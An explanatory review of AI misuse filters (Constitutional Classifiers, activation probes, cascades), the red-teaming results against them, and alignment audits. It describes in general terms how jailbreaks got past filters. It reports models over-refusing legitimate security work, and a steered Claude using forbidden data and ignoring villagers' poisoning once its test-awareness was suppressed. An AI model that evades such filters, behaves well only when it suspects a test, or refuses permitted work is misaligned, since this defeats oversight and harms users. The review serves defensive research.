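To train a filter, a developer needs many examples of dangerous and harmless conversations. Real requests for weapons are rare, and examples from past attacks soon go out of date. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) generated the examples instead. They began with a "constitution", a list of plain-English rules about which content to block and which to allow. The rules for chemical weapons, for example, allow questions about the chemistry of cooking and cleaning products but forbid help with obtaining restricted chemicals.

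A language model that had not been trained to refuse wrote questions for each category and then answered them. Another model removed any refusals. The researchers varied the examples by translating, paraphrasing and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, and they had a model invent further attacks. When a new danger appears, the developer can add a rule and generate new examples without waiting for real ones. The rules about allowed content matter too, because a classifier trained only on forbidden chemistry might flag all chemistry.

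The researchers used these data to fine-tune two language models as classifiers. One checked the user's prompt. The other rescored Claude's answer after every token and stopped the answer if the score passed a threshold.

Sharma and colleagues tested an early version by offering people up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that worked on ten forbidden questions. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and none found a single strategy that drew out even half the normal level of detail on all ten. But this version refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, so it was far too strict to use.

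A lighter version used smaller classifiers, more rules about allowed content and recalibrated thresholds. It covered only chemical weapons. On about 10,000 computer-generated jailbreaks, it cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It used 23.7% more compute and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. The paid participants had not attacked this version, so the evidence from human attackers came from a different system than the acceptable compute use and refusal rate. Anthropic's blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a week-long public trial that February. The filter held for five days, and then four participants got answers to all eight forbidden questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

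### Checking the question and answer together

Further testing showed that attackers could get past the first system with questions and answers that each looked harmless alone. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the whole exchange. This exchange classifier first checks the prompt. As Claude writes its answer, it checks each new batch of tokens together with everything before it. The team didn't need a new training method, because the existing kind of prompt classifier also worked well when given the answer.

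Red-teamers found serious weaknesses in the exchange classifier less than half as often as in the older design. But it took 50% more compute to run, because it used a larger model to check the answers.

### The cascade and its cost

A cascade saves money by using an expensive classifier only on suspicious cases. A cheaper classifier checks every exchange and passes those that score above a threshold to the second stage. If the first stage costs c₁ per exchange, the second costs c₂, and the first passes on a share p of all exchanges, the average cost is

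c₁ + p·c₂.

Let c₂, the compute the second stage uses per exchange, equal 1. In the team's first cascade, the first stage was a small language model that used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of exchanges. Average compute per exchange was 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43, or 43% of what running the second stage on everything would use. The first stage accounted for about 77% of this average, so passing on fewer exchanges would have saved little. The average could not fall below 0.33.

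The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. A newer, more efficient second-stage model would have cut compute threefold by itself, so the cascade accounts for a factor of only about two.

The first stage can raise many false alarms without annoying users, because each one only triggers a second check. Developers can therefore set its threshold low enough to flag nearly all attacks. They need to, because an attacker who can keep the first-stage score below the threshold avoids the stronger second classifier. If the first stage flags 98% of attacks and the second recognises 95% of those, the system catches 0.98 × 0.95, or about 93%.

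### A first stage that is almost free

Most of the remaining computation was in the first stage, so the team replaced that stage with a linear probe on Claude's own activations, which Claude already computes as it answers. For the open model Gemma 3 27B, a probe that reads every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running even the much smaller Gemma 3 4B as a separate classifier would take about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

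An earlier Anthropic study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), had suggested that a detector that needs so little compute could be good enough. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained several detectors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them requests for information about biological weapons. A linear probe did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the guarded model. A copy of the model's last layer, retrained as a classifier, did about as well as a separate classifier a quarter of the model's size.

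A probe that averaged its readings over the whole prompt did worse than the smallest separate classifier, because averaging can dilute a short dangerous passage in a long prompt. A probe that kept a running average across tokens and used its highest value as the score worked much better. Using either this probe or the retrained layer as the first stage of a cascade cut computation more than tenfold with little loss of accuracy. But nobody had yet attacked these detectors directly, and the researchers warned that a weak first stage might give attackers an easier target.

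*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes another way to reuse Claude's computation. After Claude answers, the system adds a short instruction asking it to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude has already processed the conversation, so the assessment requires only a few more tokens. With Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, at a false positive rate of 1%. That rate would be too high for automatic refusals, but the assessment comes after the answer and includes a priority score for human review.

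### Scoring an answer before it is finished

The probe must give a score while Claude is still writing, but each training example has only one label for the whole exchange. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one becomes dangerous later. The paragraph is labeled "harmful" in one example and "harmless" in the other, so ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% for it. A single odd token could also produce a high score and stop a harmless answer.

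Smoothing deals with the odd tokens. Let z_t be the probe's raw score at token t, before the function σ turns it into a probability. In training, the team replaced it with the average over the last M tokens,

z̄_t = (z_t + z_{t−1} + … + z_{t−M+1}) / M,

and found that M = 16 worked about best. If 15 tokens score −4 and one scores 12, the average is (15 × (−4) + 12)/16 = −3, which corresponds to a probability of about 5%. The odd token alone would have given almost 100%. Sixteen tokens in a row with a score of 2 give 88%, so steady moderate evidence counts for more than one spike. The deployed probe uses a running average instead, which mixes each new score with the previous average, because the software then has to store only one number.

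A weighted loss deals with the harmless openings. If y is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one, and ℓ is the usual penalty for a probe, the loss is

L = Σ w_t · ℓ(y, z̄_t), where w_t = exp(z̄_t/τ) / Σ exp(z̄_s/τ),

and the sum in the denominator runs over all positions s. Tokens with higher scores receive more weight. The constant τ controls how strongly the weight concentrates on them, and the team set it to 1.

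Suppose the smoothed scores at three points in an exchange are −4, −3 and 3, which gives weights of about 0.001, 0.002 and 0.997. If the exchange is harmful, the ordinary average penalty is 2.4, almost all of it for the low scores early on. The weighted penalty is 0.06, so training barely changes the low scores on the harmless opening. If the exchange is harmless, the weighted penalty is 3.0, compared with an ordinary average of 1.0, because nearly all the weight is on the one high score, which would have wrongly stopped the answer. The weights always add up to 1, so the probe can't avoid the penalty by giving every token of a harmful exchange a low score.

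Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming. Smoothing and weighting each reduced the share of successful attacks, and using both reduced it most. Reading all the layers worked better than reading only some. The best probe let through about 1.4% of attacks, nearly matching a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions.

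### Why the two scores work better together

In the final system, the probe checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The second stage doesn't discard the probe's score. It calculates

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

and blocks the answer if the result is above a threshold. If the probe gives 3 and the classifier gives −2, for example, the final score is 1.65 − 0.90 = 0.75. If the classifier is more confident that the exchange is harmless and gives −5, the final score falls to −0.60.

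Averaging helps when two detectors make different mistakes. Suppose the errors in both scores have variance s² and their correlation is r. The error in an equal average then has variance

s²(1 + r)/2.

If two detectors' errors have equal variance and a correlation of 0.9, averaging their scores removes only 5% of that variance, but if the correlation is 0.3, it removes 35%. A second detector can therefore be useful even if it is no more accurate than the first.

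Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compared how their detectors ranked the same jailbreak attempts by suspiciousness. The probe's ranking matched the Haiku classifier's less closely than a smaller external classifier's did. Combining the two external classifiers brought modest gains. Combining the Haiku classifier with the probe brought much larger gains and took almost no extra compute.

All three detectors learned from similar data, so the difference probably comes from their inputs. An attacker may disguise a request well enough to mislead a small external model, but Claude still has to understand the request to answer it. Claude's activations may therefore reveal a meaning that the small model missed. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a blog post about the new system, adds that a model's internal representations are much harder to manipulate than its answers. These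 experiments did not test that claim separately, because the red-teamers attacked the complete system and the probe by itself was tested only on old attacks.

The team chose the best weights for each pair of detectors on the same data it used to report their accuracy, which usually inflates the result. The effect is probably small here, since equal weights did almost as well. The 2025 study also offers some support, since its cascades sometimes did slightly better than the strongest classifier alone, even without averaging. This was apparently because the first stage removed many of that classifier's false alarms but few of the real attacks.

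A probe may not always need to be paired with a language model. Developers often pair the two because probes alone have been less accurate, according to *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026). The team built a probe at the AI company Reflection AI that carries information forward from earlier tokens, and trained it with a version of the same weighted loss. In tests on hacking, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a monitor that used the language model Kimi K3 to read the text. However, they set the thresholds to flag at most 5% of a deliberately difficult set of harmless conversations, so the result does not show how well the probe would work at the much lower refusal rates Anthropic wanted.

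### Four systems compared

The probe uses almost no compute and passed on about 5.5% of traffic in a trial, so the formula gives roughly 0 + 0.055 × 1 = 0.055. This is about an eighth of the first cascade's 0.43, which matches the saving that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report. The compute required depends almost entirely on p, the share of traffic the probe passes on. If the probe passed on 20% of the traffic from a biology laboratory, filtering that traffic would take nearly four times as much compute as average.

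The researchers compared four systems. They counted an attack as a serious vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

| System | Compute (older system = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
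| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The compute figures compare the filters with one another, not with Claude. Anthropic estimates that the filter would add about 1% to the compute Claude Opus 4 uses, and it would add a larger percentage to a model that uses less compute.

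The table's refusal rate for the older system, 0.073%, is much lower than the 0.38% reported a year earlier because the figures come from different filters and measurements. The 0.38% was the increase in refusals, about 19 conversations, when Sharma and colleagues applied their chemical-weapons filter to a random sample of 5,000. Anthropic noted that this increase was not statistically significant. The 0.073% is the share of live traffic refused in the first week after the launch of a later filter with the same two-part design. For that filter, the team used other models, wrote rules covering all four kinds of weapon, and set the thresholds to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

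Anthropic reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but measured against a baseline of 0.073%, the drop is 32%. Both intermediate systems also refused less traffic than the final one. The probe's main benefit was therefore that it reduced compute.

The 0.05% figure, or 500 flags per million requests, comes from a December 2025 trial in which the filter ran alongside the existing system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. Some of those flags were presumably correct, so the average rate of wrongful refusals should be somewhat lower. The rate could still be much higher than this average for chemists and biologists, whose harmless questions look more like the forbidden ones.

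### How much the red-teaming can show

The final system's vulnerability rate was almost four times lower than the older system's, but both rates depend on very few discoveries. Red-teamers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts against the older system and one in 198,000 attempts against the final one. If discoveries occur independently at a constant average rate, and λ is the number we should expect, the chance of exactly k discoveries follows the Poisson distribution,

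P(k) = e^(−λ) λᵏ / k!.

After one discovery, the 95% interval for λ runs from about 0.025 to 5.6. Dividing by 198 gives a rate between 0.0001 and 0.028 per thousand attempts. For the older system, which had 13 discoveries, the interval for λ runs from 6.9 to 22.2, which gives a rate between 0.010 and 0.032 per thousand. The two rate intervals overlap over most of the older system's range.

Two rates can differ even when their intervals overlap, so a direct comparison is useful. The final system received 22% of the 893,000 attempts on the two systems. If both were equally vulnerable, each of the 14 discoveries would have a 22% chance of being against the final system. The final system would then have one or none about 15% of the time, so a result this favourable could easily be luck.

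There is somewhat better evidence that reading the question and answer together helps. The three newer systems all do this, and they had a combined 8 serious vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts. If they were no better than the older system, they would do this well only about 4.5% of the time. For the probe, we can conclude only that compute fell eightfold without a detectable loss of robustness. The tests could have missed even a considerable loss, because the final system's interval includes rates three times that of the first cascade.

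All these calculations assume independent attempts under equal conditions. But one person may send thousands of related messages, so the true uncertainty is larger. Conditions also differed because the older system protected Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two Claude Opus 4, and the final one Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The contest rules also changed. For the last two systems, the organisers replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants sample questions with the grading criteria. They also raised the rewards for universal jailbreaks and lowered them for narrower ones. The samples probably made attacks easier, while the new rewards may have discouraged people from reporting attacks that worked on only six questions. It is hard to know which effect was larger.

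Even the number of attempts depends partly on the filter. To exclude people who were using the free access for other purposes, the researchers counted messages only from participants who had more than 5% of their messages refused. If the filter missed more attacks, more attackers could be left out of the count.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues also point out that the final system's only serious vulnerability took 30 hours to find, longer than the quickest discovery against any other system. But the quickest of 13 discoveries will usually take less time than a single discovery against an equally strong filter.

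Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. Nobody in the programme had found a universal jailbreak that made the first cascade answer every question in as much detail as an unguarded model either, but experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that system, using automated tools and considerable effort. Government testers can provide another check. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how American and British institutes looked for weaknesses in several earlier versions before release.

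Automated attacks have since become much stronger. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its own red-teaming system had matched or beaten the best human submission in all 24 comparisons, covering eight questions and three generations of its production classifiers for biological weapons. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounty programmes had taken weeks to months. The comparison does not measure the January 2026 system's vulnerability rate, but it suggests that the bounty results underestimate what an attacker with similar tools could find.

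## Keeping an activation probe accurate on live traffic

Anthropic's filter covers weapons that few people have an innocent reason to ask about in detail. Hacking is harder to filter, because security professionals ask for much the same help as criminals. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes how a team at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash as it processes a user's prompt. The findings informed the misuse probes Google has deployed in Gemini. The main difficulty was distribution shift. Probes that did well on short prompts like those in their training data could fail badly on the longer, more varied inputs that real users send.

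### Why cyber requests are hard to separate

*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a request to scan a private codebase for security flaws, which may come from the code's owner or from an intruder preparing a break-in. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four categories for its own classifiers: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. Writing ransomware is prohibited, and debugging is benign. Developing an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw, is high-risk dual use because both criminals and hired testers do it. Telling them apart requires knowing who is doing the work and whether they have permission, which a classifier can't verify from the prompt alone.

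Google Cloud reports that some attackers also made such claims, posing as students in a hacking competition or as security researchers to get help that Gemini would otherwise have refused. But a model that treats these claims as suspicious will also refuse honest users. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 prompts from a contest in which students defend computer systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused or gave evasive answers 12.2% of the time, though every request was legitimate. The rate was 30.5% for prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% for the rest.

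Models refused students who mentioned that they had permission more often than those who did not (21.8% against 11.6%). When the researchers removed these statements from the prompts, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. Newer models may do better, and the refusals came from the models, not a filter. But a probe could make the same mistake if its training data contained too few harmless security questions.

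### Training on short prompts and testing on long ones

Kramár and colleagues therefore included "hard negatives", harmless security questions that resemble attacks, such as how hackers breached the credit agency Equifax in 2017. The other data included short attack requests labelled by security experts, ordinary chat and coding prompts, and computer-generated conversations that became malicious over several turns. The final training mix had only 3,175 examples, including 41 multi-turn attacks.

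The team used separate validation data to set each probe's threshold and to choose the best of 100 training runs. The ordinary prompts in the validation data came from a different Google product than those in the training data. None of them were about coding, whereas all the ordinary prompts in the test data were. This difference made the test harder but more realistic, since a company must set a threshold before it knows what future users will ask. The test data also contained three kinds of input that were absent from the training data: very long prompts, known jailbreaks, and attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories.

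The researchers made the long harmless prompts by combining ordinary coding requests with the code of whole software projects. These prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. For the long attacks, the researchers placed a harmful request at the beginning, at the end or just before the last project.

The team left long prompts out of training because of the cost. A probe learns from the activations at every token, so if each activation has 5,000 two-byte numbers, a single prompt of 900,000 tokens produces 9 gigabytes of data. When the team did train a probe on long prompts, the activations no longer fitted in the processors' memory, and training cost 22 times as much. A developer would have to pay this repeatedly, since probes typically need retraining for each version of a model, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026).

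### Combining many scores into one

A probe scores every token, and its designer has to decide how to combine the scores. The simplest way is to average them. Suppose that 20 tokens in a 10,000-token prompt contain a harmful request and score +5, while the other 9,980 score −1. The average is

(20 × 5 − 9,980 × 1) / 10,000 ≈ −0.99.

A completely harmless prompt would score −1, so no practical threshold could separate the two. The maximum, however, is +5.

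An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight than others. It passes each activation through a small neural network and then calculates a score vⱼ and a relevance rⱼ for each token j. Its output is the weighted average

A = Σ exp(rⱼ)vⱼ / Σ exp(rⱼ).

Suppose the relevance is 4 for the harmful tokens and 0 for the others, so that each harmful token has about 55 times as much weight as a harmless one. For a 500-token prompt with 20 harmful tokens, the plain average is −0.76 but the attention probe gives +3.2. In the 10,000-token prompt, the harmless tokens are so numerous that they outweigh the harmful ones, and the output falls to −0.4. Weights that work well on short prompts can be too small for long ones. Real attention probes add up the outputs of several "heads", each with its own scores and weights, but every head can have this problem.

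Attention probes are cheap to run even on long inputs. As Kramár and colleagues show, software can update the output after each new token with

A_new = A + β(v − A),

where v is the new token's score and β is its share of the total weight so far. The software has to store only two numbers per head, not all the earlier activations.

The team's MultiMax design replaces each head's weighted average with its highest score:

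Σₕ maxⱼ vₕⱼ,

where h stands for the head. With one head, the example scores +5 whether the prompt has 500 tokens or a million. But harmless prompts have a highest score too, and it tends to rise with length because there are more chances for an odd token. If each harmless token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, the probe wrongly flags 0.05% of 500-token prompts but 59% of 900,000-token prompts.

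As a compromise, a rolling-window probe calculates an attention-weighted average for every run of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest. Kramár and colleagues adapted it from a simpler version in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie et al.). If the 20 harmful tokens are next to each other, a window inside the passage still scores +5. With equal weights, a window with one odd token at +5 and nine at −1 scores only −0.4. Like the smoothing in Constitutional Classifiers++, the averaging makes a single spike less likely to cause a false alarm.

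### Errors on each kind of input

The table compares Gemini 2.5 Flash, which received written instructions for classifying prompts, with four probes trained only on short inputs. The first four rows give the share of harmless inputs wrongly flagged, and the last five give the share of attacks missed.

| Test data | Average | Attention | MultiMax | Rolling window | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
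| Ordinary short prompts | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions | 11.4% | 10.1% | 4.7% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless security conversations | 8.2% | 3.3% | 3.3% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Long harmless prompts | 0.5% | 0.0% | 7.8% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short attacks | 13.7% | 10.0% | 15.3% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Multi-turn attacks | 63.3% | 35.9% | 30.5% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Long attacks | 99.1% | 87.9% | 0.4% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
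| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 5.2% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | 47.6% | 43.4% | 44.8% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The averaging probe missed almost every long attack, and the attention probe missed seven out of eight. MultiMax found nearly all of them but flagged 7.8% of the long harmless prompts, and a version with 20 heads instead of 10 flagged 82%. The rolling-window probe kept both error rates low. It did about as well on long prompts as an attention probe trained on them, without the 22-fold training cost. That attention probe missed 1.3% of the attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless prompts.

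Better ways of combining scores helped less with other shifts. The rolling-window probe still missed a quarter of the multi-turn attacks, perhaps because the training data contained so few. Some test sets were small. Every figure for harmless security conversations is a multiple of 1/61, which suggests there were only 61. The difference between 11.5% and 19.7% would then be the difference between 7 conversations and 12.

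Flash missed about half as many multi-turn and rewritten attacks as the rolling-window probe, but it flagged about twice as many harmless security questions. The researchers combined all the errors into one weighted figure that counts false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily. In their main results, Flash had an error of 2.04% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 2.21%, compared with 2.50% for the best probe trained on short inputs, although they write that one of their probes outperformed every language model they tried. These gaps are small relative to the uncertainty, and the probes cost over 10,000 times less to run.

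A probe's design affected its error much more than random variation between training runs did. Picking the best of 100 runs typically reduced a probe's weighted error by 0.3 percentage points, while the best design had an error 3.9 points lower than the averaging probe. But the new designs helped mainly because the test data differed from the training data. On public data sets without this difference, the plain attention probe did as well as any of the new designs.

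A developer can also change what the probe reads. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, added a short instruction after the user's message that asked the model to classify the message, and read the activations at that instruction. The software then discarded the instruction so that it did not affect the answer. They tested probes for three open models on attack datasets left out of training. With the instruction, the chance that a random attack scored higher than a random harmless prompt rose by up to about four percentage points. Most probes that used attention, MultiMax or averaging also improved.

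The instruction worked about as well when it named the classes "A" and "B" without explaining them. Naming the real classes, malicious and benign, did better only at a strict threshold, with a false positive rate of 1%. It is therefore doubtful that the benefit comes from the model analyzing harm more closely. David and Fomin do not claim that their probes detect harmfulness itself.

### Asking a language model about uncertain cases

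Kramár and colleagues also combined a probe with a language model, using two thresholds. The system lets a prompt through if the probe's score is below the lower threshold, flags it if the score is above the upper one, and sends it to the language model only if the score is in between. In Anthropic's cascade, by contrast, every prompt that the probe flags gets a second check.

Consulting Flash on about 8% of cases gave a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone. Beyond a certain point, sending more cases to Flash made the results worse, which suggests that the probe and Flash make different mistakes. The uncertainty was again large enough that the ranking could be wrong.

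The size of the saving is not entirely clear. The probe costs almost nothing to run, so if all prompts were equally long, sending 8% of them to Flash would cut the cost about twelvefold. But Kramár and colleagues report a cut of roughly fiftyfold, and in an appendix they put the share sent to Flash at about 3%. Even the twelvefold saving would make checking all traffic much cheaper.

### An automated search for probe designs

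The team also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and builds on the versions that score best. Starting from a plain attention probe, it tried about 2,500 designs and closed roughly half the gap between that probe and the best possible result. Both designs the researchers examined took maximums, as MultiMax does, although the original probe did not. The later design also used each head's lowest score.

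That design had a weighted error of 2.53%, about the same as the researchers' own rolling-window probe (2.64%). Compared with that probe, it missed fewer rewritten attacks (27.6%) but more known jailbreaks (11.3%). The comparison slightly favours AlphaEvolve because the search used some long prompts to score its candidates, though none of the candidates were trained on long prompts.

Automated search can also exploit flaws in the scoring. When the team used AlphaEvolve to improve jailbreaks, the scoring counted a missing answer as a success, so some early versions produced prompts long enough to crash the server. In the search for probes, some of the apparent progress came from lucky random starts. The researchers recommend tracking measures that the search does not optimise and running small searches first to find such problems.

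### Attackers who respond to the filter

None of these methods solves the problem of attackers who adapt to a defence, and Kramár and colleagues state that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of such attacks. In their test, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each request as a story in a single step. The rolling-window probe missed 42% of these fairly simple attacks. One MultiMax variant missed only 3.9% but flagged 44% of the long harmless prompts.

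The team also tried an automated attacker that could see whether each attempt had worked and revise it up to ten times. Revising did no better than repeating the first step independently, which suggests that the attacker learned little from its failures, though a skilled person might learn more.

### Choosing a threshold when harm is rare

Suppose that 20 out of a million exchanges are harmful, and that a filter catches 18 of them and wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest. It raises

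18 + 0.0005 × 999,980 ≈ 518

flags, and 18/518, or about 3.5%, are correct. For half of the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0018%. The rolling-window probe wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts. At that rate it would raise about 7,000 false alarms per million exchanges, and only about one flag in 390 would be correct even if it too caught 18 attacks. This is a strong reason to add a second stage.

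Kramár and colleagues chose each threshold to minimise

Σ wᵢeᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where eᵢ is the error rate on one set of validation data and wᵢ is its weight. They gave a weight of 50 to false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 to missed attacks and 2 to false alarms on security questions. One percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic therefore counts as much as ten points of missed attacks.

The weights apply to rates, not to numbers of people, so this doesn't necessarily put users' convenience ahead of safety. With 20 attacks per million exchanges, one percentage point of false alarms is 10,000 exchanges, while ten percentage points of missed attacks is two attacks. Under these weights, one missed attack therefore counts as much as 5,000 false alarms. With 200 attacks per million, it would count as much as only 500. A company therefore needs at least a rough estimate of how common attacks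 are to choose sensible weights.

In an earlier version of the study, Kramár and colleagues gave missed attacks a weight of 1, but they decided they were missing too many attacks and raised it to 5. For the rolling-window design, a weight of 1 instead of 5 reduced false alarms from 0.7% to 0.2% on ordinary prompts and from 6.7% to 2.0% on security questions. But it increased the share of attacks missed from 8.6% to 16.7% for short attacks and from 42% to 70% for rewritten ones. With 20 short attacks per million exchanges, the lower weight would avoid about 3,000 false alarms for each additional attack missed.

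Anthropic accepted more false alarms for Claude Fable 5 so that fewer dangerous requests would get through. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a deliberate "safety margin", in which the classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless. The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because an attack that shifts the classifiers' boundary slightly may unlock only harmless help. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the safeguards intervened in under 5% of sessions at launch. This figure includes correct interventions, so it is an upper limit on the share of sessions disrupted by mistake, not a false positive rate.

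Developers also need to revise a threshold as evidence from real use comes in. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an August update that reduced biology-related interventions by about 85% in the company's tests. Either a more accurate classifier or just a higher threshold can cause such a drop, so developers have to measure both the false positive and false negative rates after every change.

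### Blocking or human review

With the assumed figures, automatic blocking would stop 18 of the 20 harmful exchanges and interrupt about one harmless exchange in 2,000. That may be acceptable if the user loses only one answer. Mistakes did even less harm with Fable 5, which passed blocked requests to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. But closing an account because of one flag would be hard to justify when 96.5% of flags are wrong.

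Blocking also requires the probe to run while the model is serving users. *Undercurrent* (2026) describes software that supports inline probes, which can stop an answer, and asynchronous probes, which only observe. A server processes tokens from many users together and rearranges them at every step, so the software must track whose activations it is reading. Inline probes also need a rule for when they fail or take too long. Letting the answer through gives attackers a reason to cause failures, but stopping it would interrupt almost only harmless users, because harmful exchanges are so rare.

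Human reviewers can consider context that a probe cannot, but they are slow. If each of the 518 flags took ten minutes to review, a million exchanges would require 86 hours of work, and a service with 100 million exchanges a day would need more than 1,000 full-time reviewers. By the time they reviewed a flag, the user might already have the answer. A second classifier could reduce their workload. If it kept 95% of the correct flags and dismissed 95% of the false ones, about 42 would remain, and 41% of them would be correct. The improvement would be smaller if it made the same mistakes as the probe.

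Reviewers can also look for accounts with repeated flags, but they would find many legitimate security workers along with the attackers, because false alarms are concentrated among people whose work resembles an attack. The rolling-window probe flags 6.7% of harmless security questions, so a professional who asked 100 of them would receive about seven flags. If false alarms were independent, with a false positive rate of 0.05%, a user with 100 harmless exchanges would have only about a 1 in 50,000 chance of three or more flags. Reviewers would still need evidence of who the user is and what they have permission to do.

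## Using internal evidence in audits and incident investigations

Besides filtering out misuse, a developer needs to know before release whether the model itself is dangerous, for example whether it would deceive people, sabotage a task or do serious harm to reach a goal. An alignment audit puts the model in many situations where it could misbehave and records what it does. Evidence from the model's activations can help auditors interpret the results and, after an incident, help investigators work out why the model acted as it did.

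### Why good behaviour in an audit can mislead

Much auditing is now automated. One model, the auditor, receives a short instruction, invents a scenario, and plays the users and tools while the model under test responds. In one audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic told the auditor to set up a competition to build the best content filter and to leave real users' data, marked "Do Not Use", within the tested model's reach. This was a honeypot, a test that tempts a model to misbehave.

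The results depend on how often the model recognises the test. If it recognises a share a of the tests, and misbehaves at rate r₁ when it does and r₀ when it does not, the audit measures

a·r₁ + (1 − a)·r₀.

Suppose a model never misbehaves in tests it recognises but misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes to be real. If it recognises 90% of the tests in an audit, the audit will find misbehaviour in only 1% of them. A successor that recognises 99% of the tests would misbehave in only 0.1% and seem ten times safer, even if it behaved no better in real use.

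Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, became a practical problem with Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested the model, found little deception but couldn't rule out that evaluation awareness was part of the reason. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic chose not to publish full results from tests involving blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for financial crimes. Willison quotes its explanation from the system card, the report that accompanies a new model. The tests were all variants of three scenarios, and the model often wrote that it was in a test. Anthropic expected that the model had also recognised many of the other tests without saying so.

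### Suppressing suspicion in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's researchers looked for features that had become more active on honeypots during Sonnet 4.5's training. They labelled one "fake or suspicious content" and another "rationalism and AI safety". Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that these features responded to emails designed to tempt the model into blackmail. According to Nanda in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, researchers also used a simpler method to find a direction for evaluation awareness, taking the difference between the activations for a prompt about being in a test and one about talking to a real user.

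Suppressing such directions made the model write about tests less often and, in some cases, misbehave more. The rate of misaligned behaviour in this experiment rose from 0% to about 8%. In the content-filter competition, the unmodified model refused to use the forbidden data, but with the "fake or suspicious content" feature suppressed, it used the data and wrote that it was violating the policy. In another scenario, the model managed a mine whose runoff was poisoning villages downstream. The unmodified model identified this as a test and refused to take part. The steered model continued to maximise production after learning that 47 people had arrived at a clinic with acute poisoning.

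The obvious explanation is that Sonnet 4.5 had behaved well partly because it suspected a test, but steering may have changed more than that suspicion. A feature for fake or suspicious content could help the model detect real fraud, and a feature for AI safety could represent some of what it has learned about how an AI should behave. In that case the steered model would behave worse than the ordinary model would in real use, and the 8% would overstate the danger. Steering had not erased the model's knowledge that using the data was against the rules, though it may have made the model give the rules less weight.

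Anthropic suggests that recognising a test might simply remind the model of its ethical principles, so evaluation awareness doesn't have to involve strategic deception. It is also unclear whether the internal representation of being tested improves behaviour directly, or whether writing "this appears to be a test" does. In the steering experiments, the model tended to misbehave more when it mentioned tests less often, which fits both explanations.

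To see whether the features mattered without steering, the researchers collected ten responses to each of 100 honeypots. They used an earlier version of the model because the final one mentioned tests so often that too few other responses were left to analyse. Among the responses that didn't mention a test, the strength of the features predicted misbehaviour only slightly better than chance. This suggests a small effect, but the experiment could have missed a larger one. If nearly every honeypot activated the features strongly, their strength would vary too little to predict misbehaviour well, even if the features were suppressing it throughout.

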